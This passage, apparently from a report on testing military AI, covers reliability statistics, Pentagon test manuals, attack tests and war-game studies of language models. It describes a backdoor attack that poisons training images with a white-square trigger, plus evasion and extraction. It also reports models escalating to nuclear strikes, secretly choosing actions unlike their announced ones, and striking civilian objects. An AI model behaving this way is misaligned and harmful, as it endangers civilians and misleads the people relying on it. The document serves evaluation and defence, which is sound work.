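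The right value of ρ is uncertain. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations in practice between 0 and 0.20, though they vary widely. Those figures are for students who share a seminar group, and repeated answers from one model to one problem are probably more correlated. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of correlation between questions on the same passage, using Anthropic's language models and a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error, a measure of uncertainty in the score, was about three times as large as the usual formula implied, so the questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

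Testers cannot estimate ρ if every output succeeds, because the results do not vary. The safe choice is then to count problems rather than outputs, and 20 problems support a claim of 86% reliability. The difficulty also affects comparisons between two groups of players in a war game, since players in the same game share its events.

### What an average hides

Suppose testers show a detector 1,000 launchers under different conditions.

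| Condition | Launchers tested | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, in the open | 800 | 776 | 97% |
| Night | 150 | 105 | 70% |
| Day, among decoys | 50 | 19 | 38% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The average holds only for this mix. If the enemy starts moving half its launchers at night and parks another 10% among decoys, recall falls to 78% even though the detector has not changed. The table does not cover a new theatre of war with different soil, roads and vehicles.

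A system can also have weaknesses that testers did not expect. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, mapped the errors of a system that detects people and vehicles in drone video and found that most errors were near the edges of the frame. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to ask whether performance declines gradually or fails suddenly at the edge of the tested conditions.

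Each condition that matters therefore needs its own result, but conditions multiply quickly. Three kinds each of light, terrain, concealment and weather make 81 combinations, and 29 clean trials in each would take 2,349 launchers. Combinatorial test design reduces the number by relying on the expectation that most faults appear when only one or two conditions coincide. It selects a small set of tests in which every pair of values occurs at least once. For this example, nine are enough:

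| Test | Light | Terrain | Concealment | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Desert | None | Clear |
| 2 | Day | Forest | Nets | Haze |
| 3 | Day | Town | Decoys | Rain |
| 4 | Dusk | Desert | Nets | Rain |
| 5 | Dusk | Forest | Decoys | Clear |
| 6 | Dusk | Town | None | Haze |
| 7 | Night | Desert | Decoys | Haze |
| 8 | Night | Forest | None | Rain |
| 9 | Night | Town | Nets | Clear |

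The tests would miss a fault that appears only when night, nets and rain occur together, because the only test with nets at night takes place in clear weather. Covering every combination of three values would take 27 tests. One image per row is also too few to measure an error rate. The design helps testers find the conditions in which the detector performs poorly, and they then need many more trials in those conditions. To estimate the average error rate in service, they need a different sample, drawn in proportion to how often each condition is likely to occur, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes.

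### Using earlier tests

All these calculations leave out what testers knew before the first trial. Bayesian methods start from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible reliability, and update it with every result. If the prior treats all reliabilities as equally likely, then after n successes and no failures the probability that the true reliability is below R is R^(n+1). After 20 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% sure that the true reliability is at least 87%.

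A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the system meets the requirement, whereas 95% confidence means only that a system below the requirement would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. The Bayesian result depends on the prior, which someone has to justify.

Testers can include earlier trials in the prior. If the same model had already passed 40 developmental trials without a failure, counting them in full would raise the lower limit from 87% to 95%. If the developer's images were cleaner than those in the field, testers might count each earlier trial as half a trial, which would give a limit of 93%. In *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023) report developing Bayesian methods for the Pentagon's operational test office to combine results from contractor, developmental, live-fire, simulation and operational tests. The savings could be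 large when each operational trial needs aircraft, crews and a range. But Seif and colleagues stress that testers must first establish what they can learn from each kind of test about performance in the field.

Borrowing evidence from earlier trials goes wrong when those trials tested a different system. Suppose developers update the model and the new version fails 3 of its 20 trials. Adding the 40 earlier successes gives a record of 57 out of 60, or 95%, although the new version succeeded in only 85% of its own trials. The replacement of Claude inside Maven is an extreme case of such a change. Salako and Muhammad confine their evidence to one set of conditions and one software version. They cite a method for carrying evidence across a software change, but it assumes that the change was an improvement, which is usually what a new test is meant to check.

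Distribution shift causes the same problem even when the software stays the same, because 40 successes in the desert are weak evidence of how the system will perform in forests. Testers can guard against both problems by deciding how much weight to give earlier data before they see the new results, and by also reporting the result from the new data alone. If the system meets its requirement only when the earlier trials are counted, it needs more new trials.

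### Errors too rare to count

After n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a planning aid sends fewer than one convoy in 100,000 into a minefield, they would need it to handle about 300,000 independent planning problems without a failure. For a limit of one failure in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the number at roughly three billion.

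Smaller tests barely change an evaluator's estimate of how often a model fails. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's laboratory, Kaur (2026) considers a safety test of 520 prompts. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model gives harmful output once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. After 520 harmless answers, the evaluator should still put the probability of the higher rate at about 44%. A single harmful answer would raise it to about 61%. If testers can reproduce that answer, they know the model can make the error.

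Testers therefore need evidence other than a count of successes. Fault analysis works backward from a disaster to its possible causes. A convoy might enter a minefield because the mine records were out of date, because the planner dropped them, or because an officer misread the map. Testers can create each of these faults on purpose and see whether any later step catches it, which is much faster than waiting for the faults to occur by chance.

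Stress tests make failure more likely by using unusually hard or hostile inputs. Kaur calculates that if an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that cause no harm. These rates are only illustrative. An attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems can't help tell them apart.

Mathematical proof can sometimes reduce the number of trials needed. If engineers could prove that the planner behaves correctly on 99% of inputs, testers would need about 3,000 trials on the remaining 1% to show an overall failure rate below one in 100,000. Such proofs are hard to obtain for learned models. The Pentagon guidebook cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model.

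An ordinary program can reject any route the planner recommends that crosses a recorded minefield. After fielding, control limits on the error rate can reveal a decline in the planner's performance, but only once errors have happened. Neither measure protects a convoy from unrecorded mines, so a commander might also require engineers to check the road before the convoy leaves.

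## Testing the model and the system around it

Even thousands of trials prove little if the developer has already seen the test images or if the headquarters will run the model on different equipment. Two US documents describe how to deal with these problems. DoD Manual 5000.101, in force since December 2024, covers operational tests, and a Department of Defense guidebook from February 2025 covers the developmental tests that come earlier. The guidebook concentrates on machine learning. It treats programs whose rules were written by engineers, which may include the part of Maven that ranks aircraft, as ordinary software for which standard software tests are enough.

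The launcher detector can illustrate the whole sequence. It must meet the requirement for desert images, which is to find at least 90% of the launchers, flag no more than one in 1,000 harmless objects, and help analysts find more launchers and flag fewer harmless objects. The detector and its results are invented, but most of its faults are kinds that the two documents tell testers to look for.

### Four datasets

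The Department of Defense manual divides the data into four sets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Tuning the model during development | Yes |
| Test | Judging the finished model on cases that developer and testers share | Yes |
| Independent test | Judging how the model will perform in operations | No |

The shared test set lets the developer and the testers compare their results directly. If the developer reports 95% recall and the testers get 88% on the same images, they are probably running different versions or settings, and they can resolve that before they debate the model's performance.

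However, a good score on shared images is weak evidence, even if the developer is honest. Suppose the developer trains 20 versions of the detector, each with a true recall of 85%, and tries them all on the same 100 launchers. Each version has about a 10% chance of finding 90 or more by luck. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one does so is about 88%. The developer will naturally deliver that version, but on 100 new launchers it would again have only about a 10% chance of finding 90 or more. Versions trained on the same images tend to make similar errors, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

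Testers therefore withhold the independent test set. The manual requires the set to represent real operations and to draw on existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning. The set must also cover unusual cases and faulty inputs. For the launcher detector, it might include desert images like those in training, images with sandstorms or new decoys, and a few images that arrive half blank.

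No image in the independent set may appear in the other three sets. This rule is not enough by itself, because two photographs of the same launcher taken a second apart count as different images, and a model trained on one will do well on the other. Testers can prevent this by also separating the sets by place and date.

The independent set also loses value with use, because each time testers report a score, the developer learns something about the hidden images and can adjust the model to suit them. According to the manual, the set should grow over time, which helps if testers rely on the new images to judge the next version.

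### The model alone

The manual requires some testing of the model by itself but doesn't specify what it must cover, listing only what such tests "may include". Testers usually want to measure recall, false alarms and calibration, both overall and for each condition.

The detector finds 95% of the launchers on the shared test set but only 324 of 400, or 81%, on the independent set, so it fails. The gap suggests that it has learned to rely on something peculiar to the developer's images, apparently paved roads. In the independent set, it found 228 of 240 launchers on paved roads (95%) but only 96 of 160 on open sand (60%).

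The developer adds images of launchers on sand and retrains the model. The testers use fresh images for the second attempt because they have revealed a weakness to the developer. The new version finds 376 of 400 launchers, or 94%, and flags 10 of 20,000 harmless objects. These results show, with 95% confidence for each limit, that the model meets both.

The manual also tells testers to allow for variation between training runs. If the developer trains the model five times and four versions find about 94% of the launchers while the fifth finds 78%, the training process is unstable. The next routine update could perform as poorly as the fifth version.

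Some faults appear only with strange inputs. In fuzz testing, testers feed the software random or unexpected data, such as an image with its colour channels swapped, and look for crashes or absurd labels. The guidebook warns that models can be sensitive to small changes in input, so testers may also dim or rotate an image slightly and check that the box stays on the launcher.

Differential testing compares similar programs and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. If two detectors give an object different labels, at least one is wrong, so testers can find likely errors in a large collection of unlabelled images. The method misses any mistake that both detectors make.

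### The model with sensors and networks

A detector that passes its tests on the developer's computers may do worse in a headquarters. The manual requires tests of the integrated system, and testers now measure what reaches the analyst's screen, how late it arrives and whether the position is right.

The developer has compressed the detector's model to run on the headquarters' smaller computer, and the network shrinks the images to save capacity. When testers send the same 400 launchers through this system, the detector finds 348 instead of 376. Of those detections, 40 arrive more than ten minutes late, by which time a mobile launcher could have left. Only 308 of the 400, or 77%, reach the analyst in time, so the system fails even though the model passed.

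Because the testers used the same images, they can trace where the system lost each launcher. Suppose shrinking the images caused most of the losses. The engineers restore full resolution and give detections priority on the network, after which 372 of the 400 (93%) arrive in time and the system passes.

Faults can also arise from how models interact. Suppose a second model ranks targets partly by the detector's confidence scores. If the retrained detector gives every object a higher score, trucks may move up the list even though each model has passed its own tests. The manual therefore requires test strategies to consider each model and the models' combined results. Testers also have to work out the consequences of an error, for example whether a box 200 metres out of place would send an aircraft to the wrong building.

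Some conditions are too dangerous or expensive to create with real forces. The manual allows testers to combine real equipment with people in simulators and computer-generated forces. In such a test, they might cut the network's capacity by 90% and see whether the platform warns analysts that their images are old. Without a warning, an analyst may keep studying yesterday's image without realizing it is out of date. The simulation also needs validation, since a simulated network that never loses data would hide this fault.

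### What the manual asks about users

Operational tests must check whether users can predict what the system will do, even outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they can notice odd behaviour and react. The manual doesn't prescribe an experiment for any of this, but testers could examine it as follows.

| Question | Possible test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Can users predict the system? | Analysts look at an image and say whether the detector will find the launcher, before they see its answer | They expect it to work in haze, where it usually fails |
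| Do they notice odd behaviour? | Testers shift every box or freeze the image feed without warning | Analysts go on confirming boxes |
| Do they react in time? | Testers time how long analysts take to stop using the faulty output and warn the staff | A false target reaches the commander first |

The manual's list also includes the "existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". Taken literally, this is a poor goal, because analysts who trust a bad detector are worse off than analysts who doubt it. The guidebook's "calibrated trust" is a better goal, because it means analysts rely on the detector where it is usually right and check it where it is often wrong.

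The manual also covers workload, ease of use and the instructions given to users. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, describes surveys as often the only way to assess workload, fatigue and frustration. Analysts' behaviour is better evidence than a questionnaire of whether they notice faults, because those who missed the frozen feed cannot report it.

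A fair comparison needs results for analysts alone, the detector alone and the two together. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked companies in March 2026 for a test system that could make this comparison.

Suppose analysts working alone find 80% of the launchers and wrongly report one harmless object in 500. With the detector, they find 86% and wrongly report one in 5,000. The system passes because the analysts improve on both measures. But the integrated detector showed them 93% of the launchers, so they must have rejected some correct boxes. The testers should find out why, perhaps by asking analysts to explain each rejection, before anyone concludes that the analysts are limiting the system's performance. If the rejected boxes were mostly launchers under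 nets, better training might help.

### Attack tests

An enemy can interfere with the data, the model or the sensors. The manual requires tests against several kinds of attack, including data poisoning, evasion and extraction. These requirements appear in its rules for live fire testing, which assesses how well systems survive enemy action and how lethal they are. The manual does not describe a test method or set a limit on how much performance a system may lose.

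Data poisoning means tampering with the data that developers use to train or check a model. Suppose an intruder adds a small white square to some of the training images of launchers and changes their labels to "truck". The detector may learn to classify anything with a white square as a truck. It will still find about 94% of ordinary launchers, so testing on the independent test set won't expose the problem, but the enemy can hide a launcher by painting a white square on its roof. Testers can poison a copy of the training data and measure how many altured images the developer's checks catch. If some get through, testers retrain the model on that copy and measure its recall on launchers with the mark. The detector passes if the checks remove the altered images or if the mark does not reduce recall.

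Evasion happens while the detector is in use. The enemy changes the launcher, its surroundings or the image so that the detector misses the launcher. Testers compare recall with and without the attack. Changing individual pixels on a computer is an easy way to find weaknesses, but a real enemy would need access to the image feed. Paint and nets don't require that access, though they have to work from different angles and in different light. A range test with real vehicles under patterned nets is therefore stronger evidence of what an enemy could do.

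The headquarters might require recall to stay above 80% against an enemy who has paint and nets but no copy of the model. If the nets reduce recall from 94% to 55%, the detector fails the test. In service, an analyst could not tell from the screen that the detector had missed a target, because they would see only empty desert.

In security research, extraction usually means querying a model repeatedly to copy it or to recover information about its training data. Someone with a captured terminal could submit thousands of images and train a second detector on the answers. A good copy would let an enemy try out camouflage in private, which makes later evasion easier. Testers measure how many queries it takes before the copy matches the original's labels on, say, 95% of new images. The system passes if limits on access stop the attacker well before that point. The manual's glossary instead defines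 extraction as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques. This describes much ordinary use of AI, so a programme that followed it literally could miss the attack.

Passing these tests shows only that the system withstood the attacks testers tried. It also has to withstand ordinary hacking, since an intruder who controls the network can replace the images before they reach the detector. Separate rules for cyber tests during development took effect in February 2026 in *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), published by the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense.

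### A plan for monitoring

The manual requires the test strategy to include a monitoring plan well before fielding. The plan must identify changes in the design or environment that could call for more tests, and the programme manager must set the criteria that trigger those tests. Test organisations must also support timely detection of data drift, and ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem.

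For the launcher detector, the easiest things to monitor are the brightness and resolution of incoming images, the average confidence score and the share of objects it flags. In the desert test it flagged about 1.9% of objects. If that rate falls to 0.5%, the enemy may have moved its launchers away or learned to hide them, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

Measuring recall by checking unflagged objects by hand is difficult because missed launchers are rare. In the same test, the detector missed 24 launchers among about 20,000 unflagged objects, so analysts who re-examined 1,000 of these objects a week would expect to find only about one missed launcher each week. They could instead insert stored images of known launchers into the feed, which would quickly reveal a broken connection or a faulty update. Old images would not reveal that the enemy has new camouflage, so a good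 plan also uses reports from other sensors to look for launchers that the detector missed.

Testers can try out the monitoring plan before the system is fielded. For example, they can feed winter images to a system built for summer, measure how long the alert takes, and check whether staff can return to the earlier version. The plan fails if recall collapses while every indicator stays within its limits.

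Some programmes may not yet have planned how to monitor their systems after deployment. GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects for a report published on 14 October 2026, and three did not know whether their systems would be continuously monitored once deployed, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but the manual requires a monitoring plan in the test strategy, so early projects have reason to decide this too.

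### What the manual leaves out

The manual excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning and other advanced types of AI. It states that the department will update it when test procedures for them mature. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make a sequence of choices in a changing environment, is one way to build a planning system.

In a platform like Maven, the manual therefore covers the model that labels a vehicle as a launcher but excludes the language model that describes the vehicle to a commander. The language model is still subject to testing under a separate manual for software in general, but its testers have no mature procedure for the faults particular to it. The first manual tells testers to plan for hallucinations, its term for generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, even though it excludes most of the systems that produce them.

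The exclusion made sense. Supervised learning, in which models learn from labelled examples, was the most mature area, and its tests can compare each output with a known answer. A premature procedure for language models might have given commanders false assurance. But armed forces have adopted these models without waiting for one. The guidebook has a similar gap, and the department promised to cover generative AI and say more about reinforcement learning in later editions.

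The department had neither amended nor replaced the manual by July 2026, according to the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, which still gave the original date and no change number. The June version of the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no guide to testing AI newer than the one from February 2025. But the log is incomplete. It omits the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025, which includes adversarial and continuous testing.

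The guidance is likely to change. In its March 2026 annual report, DOT&E promised to "reexamine and overhaul T&E policy, guidance, and manuals". In the report's introduction, it did not give a date for a new version of 5000.101 or commit to adding generative AI.

In the same month, the Defense Innovation Unit began looking for a common way to test newly released models, through the request that Peck describes. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that the project, called Mystic Depot, also seeks government-defined benchmarks that resist gaming. These tools could fill part of the gap, but a request to industry doesn't set requirements for what a programme must test.

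### Criticisms and proposed reforms

Testers depend on access that the government may not have bought. The manual calls for contracts that give them the training data, the trained model and the methods behind it. However, Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that officials working on Maven told GAO they had difficulty determining which rights to data and intellectual property they would need. The officials were concerned about future competition between suppliers, but the same contracts can also affect what testers may see.

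Without such access, testers can still run a closed model on images that the vendor has never had, which White House budget office guidance recommends for independent evaluations, according to Biometric Update. But they cannot confirm that those images were absent from the training data, or run the poisoning test on a copy of it.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes eight recommendations. It calls for contracts that require developers to share information about their design techniques and engineering practices. This would help reveal "hidden AI", meaning learned components that testers or users don't know are there. The think tank also wants the department to use systems' characteristics to identify which ones need special attention, without relying on a general definition of AI or on vendors to report themselves. Both ideas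 would help with a platform like Maven.

The pace of testing is a harder problem. If developers update the detector every month and a full test with analysts takes three months, the headquarters will always be using a version that no analyst has tested. In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies did not fully reflect leading companies' practices, which are to involve testers early, test repeatedly and collect user feedback throughout. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but those for major weapon programmes and for rapid prototyping and fielding largely did not, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

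Several of the think tank's other proposals should save time. Operators would work alongside developers from early on, so an analyst might point out the missing images of launchers on sand before the first formal test. The department would give programmes shared, validated simulation tools so that each does not have to build its own. Testers, operators and programme offices would keep revising the performance measures as missions change. This last proposal is risky because people could turn a failure into a pass by revising a measure after seeing a bad score. They can avoid this by changing the measures only between rounds of testing.

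CNAS also recommends turning the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI into measures that testers can check. For a launcher detector, "equitable" could mean that it must not flag farm trucks in one province more often than in another. KJZZ reports that four of the ten officials in GAO's survey said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI. CNAS also recommends that developers make systems explainable to operators from the start. Testers could check whether the explanations help analysts predict the detector's mistakes. The remaining proposal, to adapt test safety rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, matters mainly for uncrewed vehicles and has little bearing on software that advises people.

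Faster testing can also be less thorough. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that competition with China could lead the armed forces to field systems that do not work as intended. The test office, DOT&E, now wants to greatly reduce, or even eliminate, the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. Combining their results would avoid repeated work, and DOT&E is right that dedicated operational tests alone cannot cover the complexity of AI models. But images the contractor has already used cannot serve as an independent test, so someone outside the development team still has to collect new ones and keep them from the developers.

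## Testing language models that give military advice

A commander might ask a language model what to do about a damaged destroyer surrounded by hostile boats. The model might recommend withdrawing the ship, sending other ships to protect it, or opening talks first. Experts could defend any of these answers, so testers cannot mark one as correct the way they can mark the boxes a detector draws around launchers.

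The Pentagon's test manual does not cover generative AI. Researchers have tried several ways of testing the military advice that language models give, including asking the same question repeatedly, having models play out crises, and grading their plans against legal checklists.

### Why an answer key is not enough

Many benchmarks for language models consist of questions with stored answers. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, points out that well-known benchmarks test factual recall, reasoning and programming. They are poorly suited to military planning because a strategic decision rarely has a single right answer. Even when the law supplies one, a model may know it and fail to apply it. For example, a model may correctly state that hospitals are protected and then draft a plan that shells one, because the exam question mentioned protection while the planning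 request only listed the hospital as a building on the map.

Testers can make advice easy to score by giving the model a menu of actions and counting which ones it picks. But a real staff usually reads advice in paragraphs, and a menu may prompt the model to choose an action it would never have proposed, or may leave out the one it would have recommended. Free text avoids these problems, but someone then has to decide what each answer recommends and whether the advice is good.

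The advice may also change between runs, so testers need to run the model many times. If reckless advice appears in one run out of 20, the formula for trials without a failure gives 59 as the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of catching it.

### One crisis, many answers

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, measured how much language models' advice varies, using a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats are crowding an American task force. One of the American destroyers has a mechanical fault and is trying to return to port, and the militia fires on a helicopter bringing the ship more security personnel. The model advises the US president and must write one paragraph of recommendations and a couple of sentences of reasoning.

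The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model went through 20 simulations and answered the same prompt 20 times in each. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was 1.0, the default for all five.

Comparing the answers is difficult because two texts can give the same advice in different words. The researchers used BERTScore, in which a smaller language model turns each word of both texts into a list of numbers that depends on the word's context. BERTScore then matches each word to the most similar one in the other text and combines the similarities into a score B, roughly between 0 and 1. The inconsistency score is the average of 1 − B over all 190 pairs of the twenty answers.

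To interpret the scores, the researchers altered a separate set of answers to general questions. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08 and rearranging sentences gave 0.17, while changing the meaning but keeping the wording similar gave 0.37. They therefore took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differ in meaning.

The answers from all five models varied far more than differences in phrasing could explain. In one pair of answers to the same question, which had a score of 0.72, GPT-4o mini first recommended sending more ships to ensure "overwhelming force", then recommended moving the task force further away and watching the area with drones.

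However, the score does not measure how much a difference matters. A pair of GPT-4 answers had almost the same score, 0.73, but both called for talks and for action through the United Nations. They differed mainly on whether to withdraw the destroyer, buy automated defences and allow the crews to use flares. To find out how dangerous the inconsistency is, a tester would need officers to sort the answers into courses of action and mark the ones that contradict each other.

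The wording of the question had a smaller effect. The researchers wrote two alternatives for each line of the prompt and mixed the versions at random to make 20 prompts with the same meaning. They set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picked the most likely next word and only the wording could change the advice. They left out Claude because its temperature setting did not guarantee identical answers. Rewording caused about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.2 in three of the four OpenAI models, and less in GPT-4. The researchers claim in the abstract that such rewording can matter more than random sampling, but in their detailed results it did no more than match the lowest temperature above zero that they tried.

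They also changed the crisis, the country being advised, and whether the model acted as an adviser or an automated decision-maker. These changes produced more inconsistency, which the researchers count as a fault because they assume that all these situations call for the same decision. They list this assumption as a limitation, and it is doubtful, because good advice to France about Pakistan may differ from good advice to the United States about China.

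The advice became more consistent in the next stage of the crisis, when the models had to recommend a response after an American destroyer fired on the militia and killed fishermen. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a specific incident leaves fewer reasonable options. If so, some of the earlier variation came from the openness of the question rather than a defect in the models. A staff that asks for five different options wants variation, but it is dangerous when an officer asks only once and assumes the model would give the same answer again.

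This is the published test closest to real use, because the model advises a decision-maker in its own words. But it covers only one main crisis and five models that are now old. None of them had military fine-tuning, which the researchers expect would affect the results. The 400 answers per model provide a lot of evidence about this crisis, but they count as only one problem when judging how reliable a model's advice is in general.

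### Models as players

In other studies, the model controls a country. Several models interacted in a simulated conflict in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). According to the summary by Shrivastava and colleagues, the models tended to escalate, engaged in arms races and, in rare cases, deployed nuclear weapons.

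In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with people, which most of this research does not do. They gave national security experts and language models the same US-China crisis, which Shrivastava's team later adapted. Summaries of the result differ. Kenneth Payne of King's College London describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Shrivastava's team, which includes Lamparth, mentions only different strategic tendencies and different biases about the right level of aggression. The milder summary is safer to rely on. Both 2024 studies had the models choose from menus of actions, so neither shows what the models would have advised in their own words.

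Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games in which the players could build reputations and learn about each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In every turn, both models assessed the situation, then forecast the opponent's next action. Each announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options without numbers or ranks. Occasionally an accident rule replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew the change was unintended.

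At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The rates for each model are lower because often only one side used them.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic attack or worse | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
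| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that the accident rule raised to the maximum. Someone reading a log of outcomes alone would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war both times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

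GPT-5.2 changed most when the scenario set a deadline. Without a deadline, it seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. In one game it held back for 18 turns while it was losing to Gemini, which predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 ordered nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets, and the accident rule turned them into all-out war.

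A model that looks cautious in one test may therefore be aggressive in another. The evidence that the deadline causes the difference is suggestive but thin. GPT-5.2 played 12 games against other models, and all six of its wins came in the eight games with deadlines. If the wins fell at random, this would happen about 3% of the time. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, such as a threat to the regime's survival, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. A better test would run the same scenario twice and change only the sentence that sets the deadline.

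It is much less certain that these models would give a real staff similar advice. The games rewarded winning, and some scenarios included a statement that the opportunity might not come again, which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage. The briefings also gave the leaders personalities, including one described as unpredictable, and a model that acts out such a role may be following its instructions well. No people played the same games, so the 95% cannot be compared with a human figure.

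Payne accepts much of this. "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions," he writes, and he calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. He defends the research by arguing that models could play thousands of games and help scholars explore crises, once researchers know where the models reason like people and where they do not. He suspects that training from human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but did not forbid it from doing so, though he says that outsiders cannot prove this.

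The forecasts in these games most resemble staff work, because a commander may well ask what the enemy will do next. Testers can also score them by comparing each forecast with the opponent's next action. On a scale that runs up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, Claude's forecasts in games without deadlines missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed. In games with deadlines, several forecasts were wrong just before a decisive attack. The opponents were other language models, so even an excellent score would not show that a model can predict a human adversary.

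To test whether how a model plays a war game predicts the advice it gives, researchers could give several models the same crisis twice, once as a player and once as an adviser to officers. They could then see whether the models that play most aggressively also give the most aggressive advice. Shrivastava's team varied the model's role, but they changed the crisis and the country at the same time, so their score does not isolate the effect of the role.

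### Benchmarks of legal and tactical judgement

Some military plans are plainly unlawful, even if people may disagree about which plans are wise. Drinkall therefore measured how often models chose civilian targets, without claiming to know the best choice. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 commanded countries in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. Drinkall counted strikes on civilian objects and on dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and armed forces, and assigned each strike a value for the civilian casualties it would cause.

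All three models struck civilian objects. Llama did so 3.47 times per simulation on average, and Gemini 0.90 times. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 early in the crises to 27.7 in the late turns, which a single-question test would have missed. Drinkall reads the rise as growing tolerance for harm. But a worsening crisis may also call for larger strikes, so the figure would be easier to interpret if human players had faced the same turns.

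The study does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. One such system is Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 that the company Scale AI fine-tuned to generate courses of action, among other tasks. The results for the ordinary Llama 3.1 are a reason to test Defense Llama for the same fault, but they do not show that it has the fault.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for written plans in *WARBENCH*. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, cut large wars down to single engagements, and removed the names of countries, places and weapons. In one scenario, which resembles a 2008 battle in Chad's capital, the model commands government forces and has to draft its own course of action.

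The researchers graded each plan in two ways. The tactical grade gave up to three points each for selecting targets and allocating forces, and up to two each for timing and for protecting friendly troops. The total was then converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The legal grade, called compliance, was the share of legal constraints that the model's recommendations satisfied. The researchers also recorded how often the model mentioned the constraints that applied and how often it refused to answer.

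| Model | Constraints identified | Compliance | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4% | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 28.7% | 35.0% | 1.5% |
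| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The gap between the large models and the three small ones is too wide to be due to chance, but smaller gaps could be. If each scenario contained one legal constraint, the confidence interval for Claude's 92% would be about 86% to 95%, which includes GPT-5.4's score.

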